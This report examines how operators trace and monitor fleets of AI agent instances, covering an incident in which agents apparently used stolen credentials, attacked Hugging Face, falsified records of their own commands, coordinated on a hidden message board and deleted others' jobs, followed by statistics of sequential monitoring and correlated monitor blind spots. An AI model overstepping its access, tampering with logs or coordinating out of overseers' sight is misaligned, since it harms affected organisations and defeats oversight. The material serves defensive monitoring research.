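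The AI readers made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The first AI reader did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second suggested that the first had made it sound too worrying.

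GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have noticed any. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the AI readers' accounts of motive, because the investigators could check the counts against random samples.

### What the investigators could not settle

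Some of the uncertainty was about timing, because the transcripts had approximate start and end times but none for individual actions. The investigators estimated those times and tested their method on 20 actions for which OpenAI retrieved exact ones. Even so, one agent appeared to have tampered with its transcript before the message board existed. The investigators suspect a wrong time, a misordered transcript or a misclassification. When several agents make the same discovery within hours, such errors can obscure which agent made it first.

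The two companies' records also differ. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions and dated the first one taken with full control of an outside machine to 04:01 on 9 July. In OpenAI's timeline, agents first ran code on a customer's machine at the cloud company Modal at 08:30 that day and gained full control at 11:34. These may be different events, or the companies may have kept different evidence. Hugging Face sorted the actions it recovered into roughly 6,280 clusters, about nine for each attacking agent, so a cluster in the victim's records does not correspond to one instance.

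It is also unclear how far anyone can trust the transcripts. OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. But Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of their set, in which an agent had falsified part of the record of its own commands. All the falsifications they found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. Their finding and OpenAI's may refer to different logs.

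Many transcripts had gaps, partly because resets of the agents' working environments had wiped recent activity. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the message board's records, but could not rule it out, because agents had administrator rights over the service by 19 July and OpenAI did not copy the records until 20 July. They also could not tell whether one important advance was a single agent's work or a collection of other agents' results.

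Their agreement with OpenAI covered only 26 June to 13 July. It left out the earlier message boards in training and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, so nobody outside the company has traced those events to particular agents.

### A culprit without a transcript

Anthropic traced the deletion of the jobs to one unmonitored subagent. It has no transcript from that subagent, so it cannot confirm that the deletion was a mistake.

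The right response depends on why the subagent deleted the jobs. If it mistook other people's jobs for its own, clearer labels or narrower permissions might prevent a repeat. If it deleted other people's jobs to free computing power for its own, Anthropic would have a reason to worry about every instance of that model. A log of deletions would look the same in both cases, but a transcript might have shown which jobs the subagent thought it was deleting.

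Anthropic now has controls that would very likely have stopped the subagents from running without permission checks, according to ai.rud.is. But its offline monitoring still does not cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters, so a similar deletion could leave no record of the agent's aim.

### What late tracing costs

OpenAI is now searching its records for other incidents. Since 23 September it has disclosed that agents gained unauthorised access to websites of the US and Australian governments, among others. According to The Indian Express, the review covers 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. OpenAI plans to devote more computing power to it. AI does much of the sifting, with the same risk of errors as in the Hugging Face investigation.

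OpenAI has also told over 100 organisations that its agents may have acted without authorisation on their systems. An operator that cannot yet tell exactly what its instances did must choose whether to risk warning too many organisations or too few. Warning too many is usually better, but recipients may then have to search their own records for an intrusion that never happened.

Good records also cost money because the operator has to store them for every run, including the great majority that involve no misbehaviour. For the software company, a run identifier in the network log would cut the work of tracing one login from 116 hours of reading to ten minutes. With a hundred forbidden logins a month, the identifier would probably soon save more than it cost.

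### When removing the instance leaves the cause in place

All instances of a model share the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. Many also share the same standing instructions. If the weights or instructions cause the misbehaviour, stopping the instance that misbehaved does little to prevent more of it. Suppose every run at the software company has a one in 10,000 chance of a forbidden login. If the company identified and stopped all 100 offending instances in one month, it should still expect about 100 more in the next.

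Events at OpenAI followed this pattern. On 6 July the company replaced Artifactory with a fresh copy, which erased the agents' message board. By 8 July newly started agents had built another. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running, for reasons the investigators could not determine. They included all eleven that GPT-5.6 Sol had classified as the main coordinators of the attack. Activity fell sharply, but almost a day later the remaining agents were still downloading Hugging Face's source code.

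A week later, on 19 July, agents running a different model in a separate evaluation found key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator rights. Stopping every instance that had attacked Hugging Face would not have prevented this, because the keys would still have been in Artifactory.

OpenAI therefore contained the incident by shutting down the whole evaluation and the whole family of models involved. It stopped the active ExploitGym runs and blocked new ones. By 23 July it had reported that all work with the responsible family of research models had been shut down, although it found one more, little-used version running and stopped it on 29 July. OpenAI didn't need a list of the 700 attackers to do this, and waiting for one would have left the models running for weeks.

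The cause can also lie in one instance's task or context. A bug report might contain misleading text that sends the instance looking for passwords. To check for this, the company can give the same task to 100 fresh instances. If the chance of a forbidden login is the usual one in 10,000, the company will almost certainly see none. If it sees 30, something in the task is triggering the behaviour, and withdrawing the task will help. The company can run this test only if it knows which instance misbehaved and has kept the instructions, model version and tools that the instance started with.

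Identifying the instance also helps with containment, because what it took or created may remain after it stops running. Responders at OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had made and disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used for messages. The software company would have to change the colleague's password no matter which instance had used it, but only that instance's records would show which other passwords it had read.

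Those records also show whom to notify. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said in July it would contact the owners of other affected services directly. Hugging Face corrected its account to make clear that the agents had got into an unprotected service run by one of Modal's customers, not Modal itself, so that customer needed a warning too.

Identifying many instances can reveal a trigger that no single case would prove. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved, some of which are probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to reason. An operator can find such patterns only if its records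 link each act to the task the instance was working on.

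## Testing continuously as evidence arrives

The tests for detecting and naming bad instances assume that the operator collects a batch of scores and tests it once. A fleet produces new scores for as long as it runs, and misbehaviour can continue while the operator waits for the batch to fill. The operator would do better to test every day, or after every task, and to stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Repeating an ordinary test this way causes too many false alarms, because each extra test is another chance for one to occur.

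Suppose the software company checks each morning whether the previous day's transcripts produced unusually many flags, using a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. If nothing is ever wrong and the days are independent, the company has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in a 30-day month and is practically certain to have one within a year.

Testing all the data so far, instead of only the latest day's, slows this inflation but doesn't stop it. For an ordinary two-sided 5% test on normally distributed data, the chance of a false alarm is about 19% after ten equally spaced looks and 32% after fifty. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) that someone who keeps looking at the p-value is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

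If the company applied Bonferroni's correction, it would divide the 5% by the number of tests, so it would have to decide in advance how long to monitor. Testing each day's data separately at 0.014% for a year would also ignore evidence that builds up over many days.

### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald published a test in 1945 that allows a look after every observation. His *sequential probability ratio test* compares two precise hypotheses, for example that an instance is sound and that it is bad. Suppose the monitor scores each task an instance completes. As in the earlier bell-curve model, a sound instance's scores average 0 and a bad one's average 1, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. After each task, the company

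1. calculates how many times more likely the score is from a bad instance than from a sound one, which for these bell curves is e^(score − 0.5);
2. multiplies the running total, which starts at 1, by this ratio;
3. concludes that the instance is bad if the total has reached (1 − β)/α, concludes that it is sound if the total has fallen to β/(1 − α), and otherwise waits for the next task.

Here α is the acceptable chance of condemning a sound instance, and β is the acceptable chance of clearing a bad one. With α = 5% and β = 10%, the two limits are 18 and about 0.105. An instance with the following scores would reach the upper limit on its fourth task:

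| Task | Score | Ratio | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 4.06 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.35 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 4.95 | 22 |

A sound instance scores 2.1 or more about once in 56 tasks, so none of these scores is remarkable by itself, but together they are strong evidence.

Adding logarithms is often easier than multiplying ratios. The natural logarithm of the running total, or *log evidence*, changes by the score minus 0.5 after each task, so on average it rises by 0.5 per task for a bad instance and falls by 0.5 for a sound one. By Wald's approximations, the test takes an average of about five tasks to reach a decision on a bad instance and four on a sound one. A test with the same error rates and a sample size fixed in advance would need nine.

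The lower limit is a drawback for monitoring because the test stops once it clears an instance, and an instance cleared after four tasks may still misbehave on its fiftieth.

### E-values and Ville's inequality

The company can drop the lower limit and keep multiplying as long as the instance runs. The running total is then an *e-process*, which is based on a simpler idea called an e-value.

An *e-value* is a non-negative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when nothing is wrong. The ratio e^(score − 0.5) is an e-value because its average for a sound instance is exactly 1. An *e-process* is an e-value that the company updates as data arrive. When nothing is wrong, its average is at most 1 whenever the company stops, even if the company decides when to stop based on the data so far.

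Statisticians often explain this in terms of gambling. The company starts with $1 and bets on each new score, winning money when the score looks like a bad instance's. If the instance is sound, the bets are fair or worse, so no strategy for betting or stopping can make money on average. A large fortune is therefore evidence that the instance isn't sound.

*Ville's inequality*, which Jean Ville published in 1939, turns this into a false-alarm rate. If nothing is wrong, the chance that an e-process *ever* reaches 1/a is at most a. To see why, suppose the company stops betting as soon as it has $20. If the chance of this happening is P, its average fortune is at least $20 × P. Because the average can't exceed $1, P is at most 1/20. The company can therefore raise the alarm at 20, check after every task for years, and still have at most a 5% chance of ever accusing that instance falsely. In the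 bell-curve example the chance is only about 3%, because the evidence usually jumps past 20 instead of landing exactly on it.

The likelihood ratio requires the company to know how both sound and bad instances score, which it rarely does. A betting formula used by Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, needs only scores with a known range and a known average. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, and a sound instance's average is m. After each task the company multiplies its fortune by

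1 + λ × (score − m)

where it chooses the size of the bet, λ, before seeing the score and keeps it between 0 and 1/m, so that the fortune can't become negative. With m = 0.1 and λ = 2, a score of 0.9 multiplies the fortune by 2.6 and a score of 0 multiplies it by 0.8. The average multiplier for a sound instance is 1, whatever the shape of the distribution. But if the company is wrong about m, the bets aren't fair and the guarantee fails.

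### Watching a fleet for years

An e-process that only multiplies ratios is slow to detect misbehaviour that starts after a long period of good behaviour. In the bell-curve example, the log evidence falls to about −50 after 100 sound tasks. The alarm requires about +3 (the logarithm of 20), so an instance that turns bad at that point needs about 106 more tasks to trigger it.

The usual remedy is *CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. The company tracks the log evidence as before, but resets it to zero whenever it would fall below zero, so earlier good behaviour can't offset later misbehaviour. With an alarm at a log evidence of 5, CUSUM detects the change after about ten tasks.

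However, CUSUM is certain to raise a false alarm eventually, because after each reset it can again reach the alarm threshold by chance. The usual measure of its reliability is the *average run length*, the average time to an alarm when nothing is wrong. For the settings above, this is about 930 tasks.

A test can also detect late changes while limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Zhou and colleagues do this by dividing the initial dollar among all the tasks at which trouble might start. Suppose the share for trouble starting at task j is 1/(j(j + 1)) of a dollar, so that the shares add up to $1. The share for task 101 is about one ten-thousandth of a dollar, so it has to grow about 200,000-fold to reach $20.

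| Method | False alarms for one sound instance | Tasks to notice a change after 100 sound tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all ratios, alarm at 20 | at most 5% ever | about 106 |
| Divide the dollar among starting times, alarm at 20 | at most 5% ever | about 25 |
| CUSUM, alarm at a log evidence of 5 | one per 930 tasks on average | about 10 |

CUSUM suits an operator that expects to run its fleet for years and can investigate an occasional false alarm. A large fleet requires a much higher threshold. If 10,000 independent instances each complete ten tasks a day, and the operator accepts one false alarm a month across the fleet, each instance's average run length has to be 3 million tasks. This requires a threshold of about 13 in log evidence, and CUSUM then takes about 26 tasks to detect a bad instance.

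An operator can't combine a finite average run length with the usual limits on false accusations, because any procedure with a finite average run length has a worst-case false discovery rate of one (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025, *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*). Even if no instance ever misbehaves, such a procedure eventually raises an alarm, and every instance it names is innocent. The paper proposes measuring errors relative to the expected monitoring time instead. The software company would then claim, for example, "one false accusation per month of monitoring" rather than "5% of accusations are false".

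Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, recommends change detection for deployed models because their users, tools, retrieved documents and refusal rules can all change. After an alarm, an operator might recalibrate the alarm thresholds, call in human reviewers or suspend a feature. Xie adds that if an alarm reveals a lasting change, the operator may have to suspend its earlier statistical guarantees and rebuild them on new data.

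### One alarm for ten thousand instances

A fleet operator needs to turn many e-processes into one alarm. The textbook *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes ease of combination as an important advantage of e-values over p-values. The simplest way to combine e-values is to average them. If each has an expected value of at most 1 when nothing is wrong, so does their average, and *E-values* (2019) emphasises that this holds whether or not they are independent. This is useful for instances of one model, whose scores may rise together for the same reason.

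Multiplying e-values can produce stronger evidence. *Optimal testing using combined test statistics across independent studies* (2023) notes that when every e-value is 1 or more, the product is at least as large as any other valid combination. In a mostly sound fleet, however, nearly all the e-values shrink towards zero, and so does their product. Multiplication also generally requires independent e-values, because dependence can make the product invalid. Suppose a monitor's e-value for a sound instance is 20 with 5% probability and 0 otherwise. If two instances always receive the same value, the product is 400 with 5% probability, so its average is 20 instead of the 1 it would be under independence.

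With 10,000 instances and a false-alarm rate of a = 0.05, the company raises the fleet alarm when the average e-value reaches 20, which requires a sum of 200,000. If only one instance is bad, the others contribute very little, so its e-value has to reach about 200,000. The natural logarithm of 200,000 is 12.2, so at 0.5 units of log evidence per task this takes about 25 tasks. An instance watched alone would have to reach only 20, which takes about 6 tasks.

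Watching 10,000 instances instead of one therefore roughly quadruples the detection time. The increase is modest because the threshold grows in proportion to the size of the fleet, while the evidence against a bad instance grows exponentially with the number of tasks. In a fleet of a million instances, detection would take about 34 tasks. Several bad instances would set off the alarm sooner. If 100 of the 10,000 were bad, each would need evidence of only about 2,000, which takes 15 tasks at the average rate. The alarm would probably sound even earlier, because the few instances with the highest scores would make up most of the average.

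Averaging evidence is very different from averaging scores, which dilutes a single bad instance's signal. Li found a similar effect in tests where an AI product got worse on only one topic. A single test of the pooled scores never detected the problem, while a monitor with a separate e-process for each topic did.

If the company can stop at any time, Dandapanthula and Ramdas require each instance's evidence to remain valid for someone who has seen the records of all the others, which limits how the instances can depend on each other. Suppose a confusing but harmless instruction reaches one instance at 9 a.m. and another at 10. Anyone who saw the first instance's scores jump can expect the second's to do the same, so the bets on the second are no longer fair and the 5% limit may not hold.

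### From an alarm to a list of names

The company can also use e-values to decide which instances to accuse. Under the e-value form of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, it ranks the instances from largest e-value to smallest, finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least N/(k × a), and accuses the top k. In a fleet of 10,000 with a = 0.05, the company can accuse one instance if its e-value is at least 200,000, two if both reach 100,000, and a hundred if all reach 2,000. This keeps the false discovery rate at or below 5% however the e-values depend on one another, which the p-value version does not guarantee.

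Whenever this procedure flags any instance, the fleet alarm also sounds. If the top k e-values are each at least N/(k × a), they add up to at least N/a, so the fleet average is at least 1/a, which is enough to trigger the alarm. *Multiple testing under negative dependence* (2022) states more generally that combining e-values by the rule behind Benjamini-Hochberg never gives more evidence than averaging them.

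The alarm can sound before the company can name any instance. Suppose the five largest e-values are 95,000, 45,000, 30,000, 20,000 and 15,000, and the rest are close to zero. They add up to 205,000, so the alarm sounds. The limits for naming one to five instances are 200,000, 100,000, 66,667, 50,000 and 40,000, so the company can't name any of them yet. It can keep watching all five, because if one of them is bad, the evidence against it will probably keep growing.

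### Experiments with agents and language models

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) applies an e-process to the steps of a single agent's run. After each step, a model called a *verifier* scores how well the run is going. The method learns from a few hundred labelled runs how the scores of successful and unsuccessful runs differ, and estimates the likelihood ratio after every step. In these experiments, "nothing is wrong" means the agent will give a correct answer, so they test the statistics on ordinary mistakes rather than misbehaviour.

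Because the ratio is only an estimate, Ville's threshold of 1/a may not keep the false-alarm rate at or below a. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore set the threshold from data. They record the highest evidence value in each successful run of a separate calibration set, then choose a threshold that few such runs would exceed. They compared this method with others on six sets of mathematical and general questions, using three agents. The table shows the results for one set, HotpotQA, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 40%.

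| Method | Successful runs flagged | Unsuccessful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's raw score | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, variant of Ville's threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Raw score, threshold set from data | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

E-valuator caught the most unsuccessful runs among the methods that stayed within the limit. But a 40% false-alarm rate would be useless for a large fleet, and much lower rates require far more calibration data. By the paper's formula, a 5% limit requires a minimum of about 115 successful runs, while a limit of one in 10,000 requires about 128,000. Even with the lower limit, the software company would have up to 100 false alarms in its million monthly runs.

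A simpler method can do about as well. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared E-valuator with a monitor that raises an alarm as soon as the verifier's score drops below a fixed threshold, also chosen from labelled runs. On mathematical problems, the simple monitor flagged wrong solutions about halfway through, much earlier than E-valuator. The version of E-valuator that uses Ville's threshold exceeded its false-alarm limit for one of the two models tested, at limits of 5% and 10%.

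E-processes are still needed. The simple threshold controls false alarms over a complete run because the calibration runs are of the same kind and length as that run, but it doesn't control them over a stream of tasks that continues indefinitely.

Schirmer and colleagues also found that the monitors' performance depended heavily on the quality of the verifier. The monitors caught nearly all of the harmful text when the verifier was trained for that particular kind, but less than 80% when they used a general-purpose safety classifier on another set of conversations. The researchers also tried replacing a mathematical verifier with the model's own confidence in its words, which takes almost no extra computation to obtain. The share of wrong answers caught then fell from over 90% to about 50% at a false-alarm limit of 30%.

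Continuous testing can also help a human auditor, who usually chooses what to examine next based on earlier results. Zhou and colleagues test whether an AI system reaches a required accuracy on every group of inputs that makes up at least 5% of its use. The auditor may switch between groups and stop at any time. They simulated 100 audits of each of several versions of a system that answered science questions, with a required accuracy of 85% and a weak spot in chemistry. An auditor who knew the weak spot in advance could establish the failure with as few as 15 to 25 answers.

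Auditors who followed a plan fixed in advance often missed the weakness and passed the system. Zhou and colleagues warn against treating a pass from a weak auditor as evidence that the system is reliable. Their 5% groups are also much broader than a problem as rare as one forbidden login in 10,000 runs, unless the logins are concentrated in one kind of task.

### When the monitor changes

All these tests depend on the same behaviour continuing to receive the same score. An AI monitor may change when its supplier updates it or someone edits its instructions. Li studied this problem in companies that use an AI *judge* to score the quality of another model's answers. If the scores fall, either the product or the judge may have changed.

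Li's solution is to keep a fixed set of human-scored examples, called *anchors*, and to have the current judge score one at regular intervals. The anchors never change, so a growing gap between the judge's scores and the human ones means the judge has changed. One e-process monitors this gap while another monitors the product.

Li tested the method on 60 simulated streams per condition, each of 1,200 items, from two public datasets, one of assistants' answers and one of summaries. In some streams, a different model replaced the judge partway through and gave more lenient scores. In others, the judge received stricter instructions. The comparison included a rolling test, which repeats an ordinary 5% test on recent data after every observation, and Page-Hinkley, a CUSUM-type method with a threshold set on 60 extra streams. In each cell, the first figure is for the answers and the second is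 for the summaries.

| Test | False alarms when nothing changed | More lenient judge detected | Stricter judge detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling test | 75%, 67% | 73%, 83% | 73%, 83% |
| Page-Hinkley | 8%, 3% | 8%, 40% | 65%, 100% |
| E-process | 3%, 3% | 97%, 83% | 97%, 100% |

The rolling test's detection rates look respectable, but every change it missed was in a stream where it had already raised a false alarm. The e-process raised false alarms in two of 60 streams (3%). Its true false-alarm rate could be several times higher, though the result is consistent with the 10% limit Li had set.

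Li's rule identifies the judge, rather than the product, as the cause of an alarm if the anchors' e-process raises an alarm before the product's e-process does, or within a set number of items afterwards. With 200 anchors, one re-scored every five items, and a window of 300 items, the rule correctly identified the stricter judge as the cause in 110 of 120 streams of answers and in every stream of summaries. In a related test with only 50 anchors, one re-scored every 20 items, it wrongly identified the product as the cause in 48 of 60 streams of answers.

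For a fleet, the worse danger is a monitor that becomes more lenient. Misbehaving instances then score lower, the evidence against them stops growing, and the fleet alarm does not go off. Li's product test had the same weakness. It looked only for falling quality, and a lenient judge raised the scores, so only the anchors could reveal the change. An operator can keep a set of human-labelled transcripts, including some with misbehaviour, and have its monitor re-score them regularly. The operator has to refresh the set from time to time, because old examples may not show how the monitor handles new kinds of misbehaviour.

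A slightly stricter monitor causes the opposite problem. If an update raises every sound instance's scores by 0.1 in the bell-curve example, the chance that one of the 10,000 instances ever reaches 200,000 by itself rises from about 3% to about 30%.

### Weak signals and single acts

Ville's inequality limits false alarms, but it doesn't guarantee that the operator will detect misbehaviour, or do so within a given time. Schirmer and colleagues note that E-valuator has the same limitation. They show that an operator can instead choose a threshold that limits missed detections, though this causes more false alarms. Choosing that threshold requires labelled examples of the misbehaviour, which are scarce for rare kinds and don't exist for unfamiliar ones.

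The more misbehaviour raises the score, the sooner it is detected. In the bell-curve example, a rise of s in the average score adds s²/2 units of log evidence per task if the company has guessed s correctly, so detection takes four times as long when the rise is half as large.

| Rise in a bad instance's average score | Tasks if watched alone | Tasks in a fleet of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
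| 1 | 6 | 25 |
| 0.3 | 67 | 271 |
| 0.1 | 600 | 2,440 |

Many instances never complete that many tasks. For example, each of the software company's million runs fixes one bug and ends. The company can still accumulate evidence across the actions within a run, or test whether flags have become more common across all runs. With the monitor described earlier, a fleet with no forbidden logins produces about 1,000 flags per million transcripts, and a fleet with 100 forbidden logins produces about 1,100. An e-process designed for this exact difference would need about 630,000 transcripts to reach 20. That would take 19 days, and about 63 forbidden logins would occur in that time.

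If an instance misbehaves only once, there may be no sequence of evidence to test. With Li's betting formula, one score can multiply the fortune by at most 1/m. If m is 0.1, a single act multiplies it by at most 10, which isn't enough for an alarm at 20, let alone one at 200,000. More generally, an e-value can reach 200,000 on a single task only if sound instances produce such a result no more than five times in a million. Bonferroni's correction sets the same limit for a one-time test, so continuous testing has no advantage when an instance misbehaves only once.

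An e-process can be much worse than a Bonferroni test at detecting a single extreme score. An e-process designed for a rise of 1 in the average score needs a single score of about 12.7 to reach 200,000 in one task, while the Bonferroni test needs only 4.42. An operator worried about single acts should therefore reserve part of its false-alarm allowance for extreme individual scores. If the act is irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a database, the operator also has to block it before it takes effect, because even an alarm on the same task would come too late.

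## Instances that fail together or respond to being watched

Many of the calculations so far assume that the monitor's chance of catching one misbehaviour event doesn't depend on whether it catches the others. Suppose five instances in the software company's fleet each log in with a colleague's password, and the monitor catches each login with probability 0.9. Under that assumption, the chance that it misses all five is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000.

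Suppose instead that the monitor always catches 90% of the *kinds* of misbehaviour and never catches the other 10%. Its average recall is still 90%. But if all five events are of the same kind, it has a 10% chance of missing all five, and that chance would be the same for five thousand events. A *shared blind spot* is a kind of misbehaviour that the monitor misses in every instance for the same reason.

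| Events of one kind | All missed, independent | All missed, shared blind spots | All caught, independent | All caught, shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 10% | 59% | 90% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 10% | 0.003% | 90% |

When instances share blind spots, the monitor tends to miss many of them at once. For the same average recall, this makes it harder to guarantee that at least one misbehaving instance will be detected, but easier to guarantee that all of them will be. Average recall doesn't show whether misses are clustered in this way.

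Real monitors are probably somewhere in between. If a share b of the kinds is invisible and the monitor catches each event of the other kinds with probability r, the chance of missing all k events of one kind is

b + (1 − b)(1 − r)^k

This never falls below b. If b is 10%, the company can't guarantee more than a 90% chance of an alarm, however many events occur. Events of different kinds do give it separate chances to raise an alarm. If the five events belonged to five kinds chosen at random, the chance of missing them all would again be one in 100,000.

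### Why instances and monitors share mistakes

Instances of one model share the same weights and often the same standing instructions, so they tend to misbehave in similar ways. If the software company tells every instance to get the tests passing by any available means, a hundred of them might use the password and write that the login was part of the task. A monitor that accepts this explanation once will probably accept it a hundred times. If the monitor is a related language model, as it is at Anthropic, it may make the same misjudgement that led to the login.

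The similarity of models' mistakes is easiest to measure on exam questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers. For 349 models on another set of questions, most with ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as capability rises.

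Nearly all models tend to choose certain wrong answers, which accounts for part of this agreement. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by estimating how likely the other models in their set of 38 were to choose each wrong answer. They also measured how similar two models' writing was by compressing their outputs together. The pairs with the most similar writing shared wrong answers more often than chance by 17% of the maximum possible excess, compared with 9% for the least similar pairs. So an operator may be able to reduce shared errors, but not eliminate them, by choosing dissimilar models.

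Different models' forecasting errors are also correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Averaging the forecasts of three equally accurate forecasters whose errors correlate at 0.77 reduces the variance of the error by only about 15%, compared with 67% if their errors were independent.

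Kim and colleagues ran the experiment most directly relevant to monitoring, in which one model marked the answers of others. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. A monitor could wrongly approve an instance's action in the same way. But none of these studies measured misbehaviour in transcripts, and choosing the wrong option in an exam is different from overlooking a stolen password. The studies are good evidence against assuming independence, but they don't give the operator a value for b.

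### When a common fault is easier to notice

A cause that affects many instances also produces many events. Suppose a model update raises the number of forbidden logins in the company's million monthly runs from 100 to 10,000. Even a process that has a 1% chance of catching each login is then practically certain to catch at least one, if its misses are independent.

If the monitor can't detect the update's misbehaviour, it clears all 10,000 transcripts that contain it. A person who reads 300 of the month's transcripts, chosen at random, still has a 95% chance of seeing at least one of them. If there were only 100 forbidden logins that month, the chance would be about 3%. A small human audit is therefore likely to catch what the monitor misses only if the fault is common.

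### Adding a second monitor

If two monitors each have 90% recall, it is tempting to multiply their miss rates and claim that together they miss only 1% of events. The correct formula is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

The second factor, the share of the first monitor's misses that the second also misses, is 10% only if the monitors fail independently. If they fail on exactly the same events, it is 100% and the second monitor adds nothing. Based on the separate recall figures alone, the combined recall could be anywhere from 90% to 100%. To measure it, the operator has to test the second monitor on events the first one missed. If the first misses 100 of 1,000 test events and the second catches 40 of those 100, the combined recall is 94%.

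How the operator combines the verdicts also matters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) polled 15 models on legal questions. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of questions, the best single model on 90.5%, and at least one model on 98.4%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems, with similar results. Majority voting gained less than half of what it would have if the models had failed independently, and no group of models beat the best single one.

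A majority vote is therefore a poor rule for an operator that wants to avoid misses. Raising the alarm whenever any monitor flags a transcript can't lower recall, but it can increase false alarms. If 15 monitors each flag 0.1% of harmless transcripts, together they could flag up to 1.5%, or about 15,000 of the company's transcripts in a month.

Buying monitors from different companies may not help much. Jha (2026), in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, tested 24 monitors from nine model families on short programs, some with a hidden backdoor. Better monitors agreed with each other more, mainly because they found the same real backdoors. Pairing a monitor with an equally capable one from another family detected no more than pairing it with one from the same family, within the margin of chance. The benefit of adding a monitor also shrank as the monitors improved. Jha tested single programs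 rather than long agent runs, and the result concerns how monitors are related to each other, not to the model they watch. Still, an operator who can afford either a better monitor or a second one from another family should probably buy the better one. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) is more favourable to mixing vendors, citing an experiment in which three-way voting cut average failures from about 387 to 131. But it also calls vendor labels weak evidence of independence and recommends measuring the correlation again after every model update.

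Monitors that examine different things are more likely to fail separately. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes layers of this kind. The table shows what the main kinds of monitor can add.

| Kind of monitor | What it examines | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | The agent's words and commands | Acts that the transcript omits or justifies convincingly |
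| Activation probe | The model's internal activity | Misbehaviour unlike the probe's training examples |
| Fixed rule | Particular commands or data fields | Anything that nobody wrote a rule for |
| Network or server log | Connections and logins | Harm done through permitted connections |
| Person reading a random sample | A few whole transcripts | Rare events |

Even monitors of different kinds fail together if they depend on the same false record. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) argues that diversity within a group of AI reviewers doesn't help when they all read the same faulty evidence.

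In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) had twelve small language models from four families check proposed payments against one of three sources of evidence. Every attack that reliably fooled monitors into approving a fraud came through one source and fooled only monitors that read that source. Zanolini therefore proposed approving a payment only if monitors reading at least two sources agree. On new data, this rule was as safe as the best rule that simply counted votes, and it blocked 0.9% of correct payments rather than 7.4%.

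The rule failed under some attacks. In the worst case, an attack made so many monitors reject correct payments that the remaining approvers all read the same source. Adding an ordinary program that compares the data fields, and that persuasive text cannot influence, solved this for the attacks Zanolini measured. The result probably applies to other actions that an operator can check against independent records, such as whether a login belongs to the person on shift. It helps less where no such record exists, such as when judging whether an agent's summary is misleading.

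### Coordination that shows only in the group

Coordination between instances may not be visible in any single transcript, as with the message board that agents used before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI describes that message board as communication through unauthorised channels. A fleet-level signal would measure relationships between instances, such as which ones exchange data, whether instances with unrelated tasks read the same unusual file, and how many write to a service from which they should only download. If no instances normally write to that service, counting those that do is enough.

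Other signals depend on which instances contact each other. Suppose 10,000 instances run at once, and each normally exchanges data with an average of 0.5 others, chosen at random. The fleet then has about 2,500 contacts, give or take 50, and about 900 instances have two or more contacts. If the company groups together all instances joined by chains of contacts, the largest group usually contains about 20 instances and hardly ever more than 40.

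Now suppose 100 instances coordinate by passing messages along a chain. This adds 99 contacts, which raises the total by only two standard deviations. Each member gains about two contacts, but hundreds of sound instances also have that many. The largest connected group, however, now contains about 200 instances, far more than chance would produce. Only half of them belong to the chain, and the rest had ordinary contact with a member. The company can detect the coordination fairly easily but still has to work out which instances took part.

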